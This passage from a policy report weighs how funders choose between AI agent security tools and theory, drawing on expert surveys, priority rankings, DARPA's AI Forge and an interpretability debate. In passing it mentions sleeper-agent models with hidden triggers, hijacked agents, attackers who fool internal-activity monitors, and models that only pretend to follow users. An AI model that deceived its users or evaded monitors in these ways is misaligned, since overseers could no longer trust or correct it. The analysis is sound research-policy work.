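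| OpenAI, on its own safety work (OpenAI) | Not disclosed | – | Closely tied to building its products |
| US government, for CAISI (Gates and Szakal) | $11 million, with $28 million requested | One year | Covers many dangers besides agents |
| Alignment Project (UK AI Security Institute) | £27 million | One round of grants | Covers alignment in general, and includes company money |
| June 2026 call (Schmidt Sciences) | Up to $10 million | Projects of one to two years | A maximum, with no awards announced yet |
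| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million | One year | Seems to cover all its grants, not only multi-agent security |
| Hewlett Foundation (Paris Peace Forum) | $100 million | Five years | A pledge, mainly for protecting critical infrastructure |

These amounts are too different to be added together, and the best-known ratio in this area is unreliable. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that philanthropy spends about one dollar on AI safety and security research for every $400 spent on making AI more capable. But the figures behind this estimate, about $200 million of philanthropy and "hundreds of billions" of investment, imply a ratio nearer to one in 1,000. Neither ratio includes what the laboratories themselves spend on safety.

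### Will the market supply the tools?

The market will probably pay for tools that large companies use. The four funding rounds total 31 times the maximum of the June call, and about three quarters of the $414 million that 13 companies securing AI systems and agents raised in 2024 and 2025 combined, by the Software Strategies Blog's count. New companies are also entering the field. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) cites figures from the investor DataTribe showing that AI security was the largest category of first investments in cybersecurity start-ups in the second quarter of 2026. All but one of the companies in that category were built around securing agents. A charity that paid for one more monitoring product for large companies would therefore change very little.

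Companies have little reason to publish incident reports, because describing how an attacker hijacked an agent helps competitors and brings bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Mahmood argues that in America, fear of antitrust scrutiny also deters AI laboratories from working together on security, especially since December 2024, when regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Mahmood wants the government to state that sharing information about threats is legal. That would cost almost nothing, and a larger research budget is no substitute for it.

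Open-source defences also lack a paying customer. People who run Nanobot at home won't buy security products designed for banks, and the developers who could make Nanobot's sandbox work on every operating system would earn nothing for it. Mahmood suggests that CAISI could publish open-source tools, such as automated monitors, for agencies and other institutions that can't build their own.

Common tests may be the most valuable of these goods, because the market for tools works badly without them. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad, they can end up refusing to pay extra for quality, so owners of good cars stop selling. Buyers of security filters have a similar problem. Adaptive attacks usually beat the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, but a customer could hardly have learned that from the sellers' marketing. A seller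 can pay to test its own product but will be tempted to choose an easy test. A hard test that everyone uses would help every buyer and reward the sellers whose products work.

Companies may not adopt even good tools if doing so would put them at a disadvantage to competitors. Mahmood points out that a laboratory that monitors its agents carefully has less money for improving its models than a rival that doesn't. Paying somebody to invent a better monitor would help only if the new monitor were also cheaper to use. A standard that all laboratories had to follow would address the problem directly.

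A simple formula shows how much this can change a funder's ranking. If V is a project's value and a is the chance that somebody else would have paid for it at about the same time, then

value of the grant = V × (1 − a)

Suppose a monitor for large companies is worth 10, a theoretical result 6, and a system for sharing incident reports 5. If the chances that others would pay for them are 90%, 50% and 20%, the grants are worth 1, 3 and 4. In this invented example, the least valuable project is the best one to fund. So a funder that avoids competing with the market won't always do best by putting theory first.

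Work that is partly research and partly engineering may have the most trouble finding money. The Paris Peace Forum consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about work combining AI and cybersecurity. Researchers complained that reviewers judged their projects too applied for research funding and too immature for deployment funding. Researchers who want grants have a reason to complain about funders, but this complaint fits several problems in agent security, such as checking a policy against a user's words.

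### Companies that pay for theory

Some companies do fund theory, so the other half of the argument, that no company will pay for it because nobody sells it, is also only partly true. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (£5.6 million) for a portfolio that includes work on computational complexity, game theory and cryptography. The company says laboratories are best at research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders may do as well or better at conceptual and theoretical work. It also wants some research to remain useful if today's main methods stop working. Microsoft paid the researchers who developed FIDES, and Google DeepMind is one of the funders of the June call.

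These companies are large enough to keep a good share of the benefit, as the developer with 30% does in the example above. They may also want publicity or early contact with researchers they might hire. FIDES is the easiest case to explain because it adapts an existing theory to something Microsoft sells. A theory of how agents from rival companies behave together is much harder to justify to shareholders.

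Funding for theory is also easier to interrupt. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 of them. The institute said in February that it would open another round in the summer, but later wrote on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A team that needs four years for a sequence of results can't plan around funding this uncertain. The number of applications doesn't prove that the rejected projects were good, but another funder could sensibly look at the 41 that reached the final stage and weren't funded.

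### What two think tanks would have governments do

The Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists have published detailed proposals for filling these gaps, and neither would leave tools entirely to the market.

*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, concerns models that have been secretly altered to misbehave when they meet a particular trigger. It argues that the laboratories are racing one another and have too few experts for each to build its own defences, that non-profits are too small, and that existing government programmes lack the money or the mandate. It proposes a new office with $250 million for a pilot, in which one team would try to plant such triggers and another would try to stop it. About 80% of the work would go to outside organisations, and the laboratories would share a single set of tools. This would be a large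 public programme for building tools, even though the market was expected to supply them.

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress also estimated what CAISI would need to do everything the government's AI Action Plan asks of it. The institute put CAISI's current resources at about $15 million a year, a figure that exceeds the appropriation because it includes part of a loan. A limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. The equipped version could also help run a centre that takes reports of AI-enabled attacks from banks, utilities and others and warns the rest. The institute's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* repeats the request for at least $84 million.

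That estimate adds up the cost of assigned tasks but doesn't show what each would achieve. It may also be too low. Based on its percentages, only about $6 million of the $84 million would go to computing power, and the Paris Peace Forum warns that evaluators with too little computing power will underestimate what a model can do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI further, at $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million to set up. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a separate research centre, which the Commerce Department would sponsor and which would have more flexibility than an ordinary agency.

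Kraprayoon's memo is more useful to a funder choosing between research and tools, because it matches the type of funding to the maturity of the work. Quick, small grants from the National Science Foundation would suit basic research. If engineers can state a clear technical goal, the government could promise to buy a product that meets it. The defence research agency DARPA would take on riskier programmes. A promise to buy could work well for agent security once a common test exists, but without one the government couldn't tell whether a product met the goal.

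Kraprayoon also proposes a consortium in which companies provide models and computing power. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems, and the companies would keep full commercial rights to the results. This would give academics access they badly need. But the companies already have good reasons to solve these problems, so the public could pay for work the companies would have done anyway. The government could reduce that risk by limiting the consortium to problems that several companies share and requiring it to publish the tests and tools it develops.

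### Does laboratory money shape outside research?

Drug research gives some reason for concern. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results more often when the manufacturer had paid for them. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI security. Company researchers do sometimes publish findings that are awkward for their employers. For example, Nasr and colleagues, who include Google DeepMind staff, broke Google's own filter, Model Armor, along with the other defences they tested.

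A laboratory can more easily influence which questions researchers ask than what they find. If it mainly funds work on monitors and protocols, few academics will study whether companies should withdraw some kinds of agent, even though nobody has forbidden it. Charities can have the same effect. The Paris Peace Forum notes that AI safety research grew after 2016 largely because of one foundation, whose preferences shaped fellowships, grants and new organisations at once. Some researchers told the forum that they fit their plans to funders' priorities rather than to the gaps they think matter most. A field with several kinds of funder, including companies, is at least less dependent on any one funder's preferences.

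OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project came with reasonable safeguards. The company says its money doesn't influence selection and only funds more of the projects that had already passed review. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million, enough for 12 average-sized grants, so the programme could have gone ahead without it. But the programme isn't fully separate from AI companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists an advisory board that includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. People with such ties often know the subject best, but the institute would do well to publish its rules on when they must stand aside.

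The June call gives a laboratory a more direct role, since Google DeepMind is one of the funders that jointly consider applications. Schmidt Sciences manages the process, and non-profits lead the projects and normally own the results. The funders could add to these protections by letting independent reviewers make the final choice or by publishing how each funder voted.

Laboratories may gain more influence by controlling access to their models than by giving grants. Industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Most independent researchers can study the best models only on terms that the developers set and can withdraw. A researcher who publishes an unwelcome result can keep a grant already received from a pooled fund, but may lose the company access needed for the next experiment. Funders could ask laboratories that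 join their calls to promise in writing to maintain access for the whole project, whatever the researchers find.

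## How agendas are chosen when deployment is close

Funders of agent security have to choose among hundreds of possible projects. If nobody sets an agenda, researchers choose for themselves, and the result can be lopsided. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1. About two thirds of the 85 concerned what an agent reads, such as injected text. Only four (4.7%) concerned what it does, such as misusing a tool or escaping from a sandbox, although the Medicare breach was a failure of this kind. A single reviewer classified most of the papers, but classification errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

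To correct such gaps, funders can ask experts to score topics, let the people who use AI systems choose the problems, or start from a near-term goal and work backwards. These methods lead to quite different amounts of basic research.

### Fifty-three specialists and 105 topics

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, ran a survey between December 2024 and March 2025. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, describe how they invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of papers on the topics in question, and got answers from 53. Each respondent picked the fields they knew and said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each topic:

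- Importance: solving the topic's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score of up to 25. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25, and six of the top ten topics were about testing models for dangerous abilities. For funders with less than $10 million and two years, O'Brien and colleagues recommended independent tests of this kind, tools that help people oversee models, and testbeds for groups of agents. A year later, the June 2026 call on networks of agents also began with testbeds.

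The topics closest to agent security got very uneven scores for tractability:

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Measuring multi-agent systems | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.4 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.3 | 6–7 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 6–7 |
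| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes, of more than $10 million over two to five years, for topics like supply-chain security and confidential computing. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data and code while a computer is working on them.

Two thirds of the important but hard topics are security engineering, which doesn't fit the common view that tools are quick to build and theory is slow to develop. Access control has the largest gap between importance and tractability of any topic in the survey. A company can restrict its email assistant in a few days, but making access control work across a large laboratory's systems means changing software that thousands of people use every day. The other hard topics mostly involve understanding models more deeply.

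Theories of machine learning ranked near the bottom, but this is weak evidence for putting tools first because the definitions produced much of the result. Respondents had to judge what $10 million could achieve in two years, so a theory that needs six years would score badly on tractability even if everyone expected it to succeed. These topics also mostly concerned why training works rather than how to prove that an agent is secure.

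The survey's threshold for importance also limits what readers can learn from it about agents, and a bank that wants to know how to protect its agents needs a different survey. Even the Binance theft falls below the threshold, so respondents had little reason to give a high score to a defence that only prevents losses of that size.

The survey's samples are also small. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 topics out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and it would have come third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. Respondents probably also thought well of their own fields, since they had chosen to work in them. The survey is more convincing about broad patterns, such as the high scores for all three multi-agent topics, than about whether a topic ranks fourth or ninth.

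### Two rankings from one workshop

In July 2026 the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and several partners published an agenda that also takes account of effort. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, worked as follows:

1. They interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
2. They held a workshop for 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5.
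3. They asked seven other experts how much effort each project would take.
4. They searched for serious work already under way on each project.

They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term is a crude version of the test for market failure. If three groups are already working on a problem, the formula gives a fourth group a quarter of the credit.

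Gekker and colleagues took the top ten projects by importance and the top ten by cost-effectiveness, merged three that overlapped, and added one to fill a gap. This produced 18 priority areas. A dash in the table means the area isn't on that published list.

| Priority area | Rank by importance | Rank by cost-effectiveness | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 1 | – | 46.89 | 0.18 |
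| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 | 32.50–46.75 | 0.08–0.59 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 3 | – | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | – | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 5 | – | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Public-private partnerships | 6 | – | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 7 | – | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 8 | – | 35.54 | 0.03 |
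| Formal verification of security properties | 9 | – | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10 | 4 | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Resource hub | – | 1 | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | – | 2 | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Incident response playbooks | – | 3 | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Threat models for AI that attacks its own host | – | 5 | 29.13 | 0.65 |
| Technical security standards | – | 7 | 32.50 | 0.54 |
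| Analysis of how AI abilities affect society | – | 8 | 13.18 | 0.53 |
| Standard vocabulary | – | 9 | 15.20 | 0.51 |
| Background checks for sensitive staff | – | 10 | 24.20 | 0.48 |

Only two areas are on both the list of important priorities and the list of cost-effective ones. Most of the cost-effective priorities are documents a small team could write, such as a specification, a playbook or a glossary. The important ones mostly need a government, new hardware or difficult research. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* calls the cost-effective priorities "foundational" in the sense that other people can build on them, but few of them are foundational research.

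Formal verification shows how much the lists differ. Here it means designing mechanisms that provably prevent an AI system from taking particular dangerous actions, and it is the closest item on either list to the theory ARIA wants to fund. Its importance score is four times that of the resource hub, an open collection of security tools and training materials. But the hub's cost-effectiveness score is about 75 times higher, because the hub takes far less effort or has far fewer people already working on it.

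Permission frameworks rank third for importance and nearly last for cost-effectiveness. This matches the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, in which experts rated access control as very important and very hard. Confidential computing shows the same pattern in both studies. The two groups of experts answered different questions more than a year apart, so their agreement is better evidence than either ranking alone.

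A high cost-effectiveness score is a reason to do a project early, but not necessarily to give it most of the money. A resource hub might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Once a good one exists, a second adds very little, so the funder still has to decide how to spend the remaining millions.

### One vote for first place

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted them from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They based these numbers on the wording of the participants' guide. Some security problems probably do matter ten times as much as others, and an ordinary average would hide that. However, the conversion lets one enthusiastic person outweigh everyone else in a small group.

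The resource hub is a clear example. Its published average and standard deviation fit only one pattern of votes: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The single 5 contributes 100 of the 105 points. If that expert had given a 4, the hub's importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness rank from first to below the top ten. A single 5 also seems to explain why incident response playbooks ranked third.

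The importance ranking has the same weakness. The published figures imply that the deterrence strategy, which ranked first, averaged 4.0 on the original scale, while formal verification averaged 4.1. The strategy came out far ahead because four of nine people gave it a 5, compared with three of ten for formal verification. That difference is too small to justify moving money from one to the other.

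Another problem is that the formula counts existing efforts without measuring their size or quality, so five underfunded university projects reduce a topic's score as much as five large programmes would. Gekker and colleagues also looked for unpublished work, but companies keep some of it secret.

The authors also disclose commercial interests. Irregular sells red-teaming and security audits to AI companies, and its staff helped design the study. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents and could benefit from the recommendations on permissions and formal verification. RAND had reviewers without such interests check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' businesses.

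The published lists don't look as if anyone adjusted them to help Irregular. Auditing protocols scored second-highest for cost-effectiveness, but Gekker and colleagues left them out of that top ten because they were already on the importance list. This avoids duplication but hides one of the most useful results, which is that no other project scored so well on both measures. That result doesn't depend on one vote. A funder could reasonably support auditing protocols and ask a body that doesn't sell audits to write them.

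### Problems set by the users

DARPA and the National Science Foundation asked the intended users which problems to solve. Their programme, AI Forge, began with a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on a set of challenges, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers. They chose problems without an immediate commercial payoff because companies would otherwise leave them underfunded. The public announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), followed on 1 June.

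The first list has 15 challenges. Five are about interpretability (understanding why a system did something), five about control, and five about robustness against attackers. Several come close to the problems in agent security that researchers and product teams have struggled with:

- Sandboxes that can guarantee limits on an agent's actions and on where its information goes.
- Ways to correct or stop an agent while it is working.
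- Defences that still work against an attacker who probes the system and adapts.
- Protocols that keep a group of agents working together after an attacker has taken over some of them.
- Tests of robustness that officials can rely on when they decide whether to deploy a system.

Users can add practical knowledge to an agenda, as the sandbox challenge shows. According to the guide, checking every action before it happens could make a large system far too slow. The guide suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and checking others afterwards or by sampling. Someone who has to run the system would notice the speed problem early, while a theorist might ask for proof that every action is safe.

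*About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, explains how the programme chooses projects. A university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", then makes the final selection. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council. The programme expects the teams to use open-source licences.

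DARPA's main programme page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses to the programme's first request for information. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026) told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first round had a limit of $1.5 million. That round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*.

DARPA revises the challenges every six months, somewhat less often than ARIA plans to revise those in its Arena. The second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges, down from 15, and a new group about assurance, meaning evidence that people can trust a system for a particular job. It also adds the control of AI systems that do their own research. Unlike the first list, it has no challenge with "multi-agent" in its title, though a broader challenge may cover the subject.

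Revising the agenda frequently suits a fast-moving technology, but a 12-month project will outlast at least one revision. A team that starts work on protocols for groups of agents could finish and find that the council is now more interested in something else. The council could reduce this risk by promising to keep each challenge open until its first projects have reported, and it could still add new challenges in the meantime.

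User-led agendas can also leave people out. Military and intelligence agencies have different needs from a small accounting firm or a family that uses OpenClaw, neither of which was at the workshop. Some results, such as a good sandbox, will help everyone who uses an agent. But the agencies are unlikely to ask for a permission screen that a tired person can understand, or a way for small businesses to share incident reports.

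These users asked for some very ambitious research as well as tools. The guide's goal is for multi-agent systems to be "architecturally incapable of being manipulated" into catastrophic failure. No team will achieve that in a year with $1.5 million. Comparable research in Project Hindsight took about nine years, so the first demonstrations will be early steps, and the council will have to avoid choosing only projects that look good after 12 months.

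### A workshop without a ranking

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a broader discussion on 20 and 21 April 2026. The NSF requested it, so the same agency was using two methods at once. The event programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists sessions on what AI security means, how to model threats, which older security practices still apply, how to secure agents, and how to test systems. Each session combined a panel with a discussion open to everyone present or watching online.

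The speakers included people from both sides of the argument about theory and tools. Kathleen Fisher, the head of ARIA, spoke about how AI, cybersecurity and formal methods are coming together. She had previously run a DARPA programme that produced provably secure software for military vehicles. Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois spoke about why research cycles need to be shorter. Other panels included staff from Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm, who could describe what happens when companies try to use research.

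The workshop's organisers set aside 50 minutes at the end for participants to identify priorities, gaps and possible investments. That is enough time to collect ideas but far too little to compare them carefully. D'Amico wrote in *Securing AI Systems* (May 2026) that the workshop would inform a paper on research priorities and gaps, meant to help researchers coordinate their work.

Meetings like this help researchers find topics that a fixed questionnaire would miss, and learn when somebody has already solved their problem. But they rarely force anyone to say that a topic should get less money. If the paper lists 20 priorities without costs or an order, funders can cite it to support what they already wanted to do.

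### Working back from a near-term goal

A research team can also choose a practical result it wants soon and work out what it would have to learn to achieve it. The best-known recent example comes from interpretability. The field's ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a model completely, which could eventually explain why some injections against agents work.

At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had turned away from this aim during the year. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and other members explained why in an essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, such as large models acting as agents over many steps. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study many worrying kinds of behaviour directly.

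The team had already had a discouraging result in March 2025. It had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features that people can try to understand. When the researchers tested whether these features helped detect harmful requests, a linear probe did better. A linear probe is a much simpler and older method, a classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity.

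The essay recommends a different way of choosing projects:

1. Choose a goal that would clearly help advanced AI go well.
2. Find a task that researchers can measure now and that tracks progress towards the goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning.
4. Develop a new method only if those fail.

Nanda and colleagues still allow for curiosity-driven work, but they want researchers to limit the time they spend exploring and then use a real task to check what they have learned.

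A team that wanted to protect the email assistant could start with the goal of stopping a hijacked assistant before it sends anything. The measurable task might be to tell hijacked runs from normal ones using only the model's internal activity just before it writes a command. The team would try a probe first. If the probe caught nearly every hijacking and rarely stopped legitimate work, the team wouldn't need to know exactly how the model represents an instruction.

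This approach can produce results quickly. In January 2026, members of the team reported that their research on probes had helped Google deploy monitors against misuse in Gemini, its main AI model.

A few days after the essay, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the other programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that understanding a mechanism helps most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that follows its user's wishes and one that only pretends to may act identically in every test. Gao compared pragmatic work to finding a bug by printing a few values from a program, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows everything the program is doing. Future AI systems may be very different from today's, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to them.

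Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious work had stalled. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues had trained small language models in which most of the connections were zero. The circuits that performed specific tasks in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. The researchers could check a circuit by switching off the rest of the model and seeing whether the circuit still worked. However, the tasks were very simple, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right mark, and these models need far more computing power than ordinary ones.

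The survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that both sides were partly right. Respondents rated a mechanistic understanding of how models reason 5.00 for importance but only 3.50 for tractability. They rated testing and applying interpretability methods 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability. Very few people rated the first topic, but the pattern fits the view that full understanding is worth more and takes longer.

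For a company that needs a monitor next year, the pragmatic team's advice is clearly better. The main danger is choosing a measurable task that leaves out the hard part, which is stopping attackers who know about the monitor. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers could fool probes and other monitors of a model's internal activity. A probe that catches every hijacking on a fixed list may therefore fail as badly as the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. This danger is much smaller if the task includes attackers who know about the probe.

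Gao's argument about future systems is harder to answer, because a pragmatic team can only measure its progress on models that exist. But the dispute matters less for the field than for any one team. Nanda and colleagues argued that more researchers should do pragmatic work, which still allows others to continue the ambitious programme. A laboratory with 20 interpretability researchers can split them between short-term and long-term work.

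### Three projects and two horizons

A worked example shows how much the choice of horizon can matter. Suppose a funder is considering three projects that cost the same:

- A playbook for responding when an attacker hijacks an agent. A talk abstract published by NIST (2026) describes a proven four-phase procedure for ordinary computer incidents that could serve as a starting point, though each phase needs rethinking for AI.
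- Better data labels, which would let an assistant read a stranger's email and then continue working without constant requests for approval.
- A new theory of secure dealings between agents that belong to different organisations.

The funder scores each project from 1 to 10 for its importance if it succeeds, and estimates its chance of success and the time until people can use it. Over a horizon of H years, with L years until use,

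score = importance × chance of success × (H − L)

If the result comes after the horizon, the score is zero. The scoring uses the earlier timing model but replaces the share of losses removed with importance. All the estimates are invented.

| Project | Importance | Chance of success | Time until use | Score over one year | Score over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident playbook | 2 | 90% | 3 months | 1.35 | 8.6 |
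| Better data labels | 5 | 50% | 9 months | 0.63 | 10.6 |
| New theory | 10 | 40% | 2 years | 0 | 12.0 |

The order reverses completely. The playbook is best for horizons up to about two years, the labels for two to four years, and the theory after that. Over the two-year period that O'Brien and colleagues used, the theory scores zero and the other two score almost the same. So an official who writes "results within two years" into a call rules out the theory, perhaps without meaning to.

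The ranking also depends on the chance of success, which is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the theory's chance is 30% instead of 40%, its five-year score falls to 9.0, below the labels. At 20% it falls to 6.0 and comes last. The labels are second on both horizons, and over five years they beat the theory unless the theory's chance of success is above about 35%. They are therefore a sensible choice for a funder who isn't sure about either number.

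Costs complicate the ranking further. If the playbook costs $100,000 and each of the others costs $1 million, the playbook is easily the best value per dollar on both horizons, for the same reason that cheap documents lead the cost-effectiveness list in *AI Security Priorities*. But a funder with $1.1 million can pay for the playbook and still have $1 million left, which should go to the labels on a one-year horizon and to the theory on a five-year horizon.
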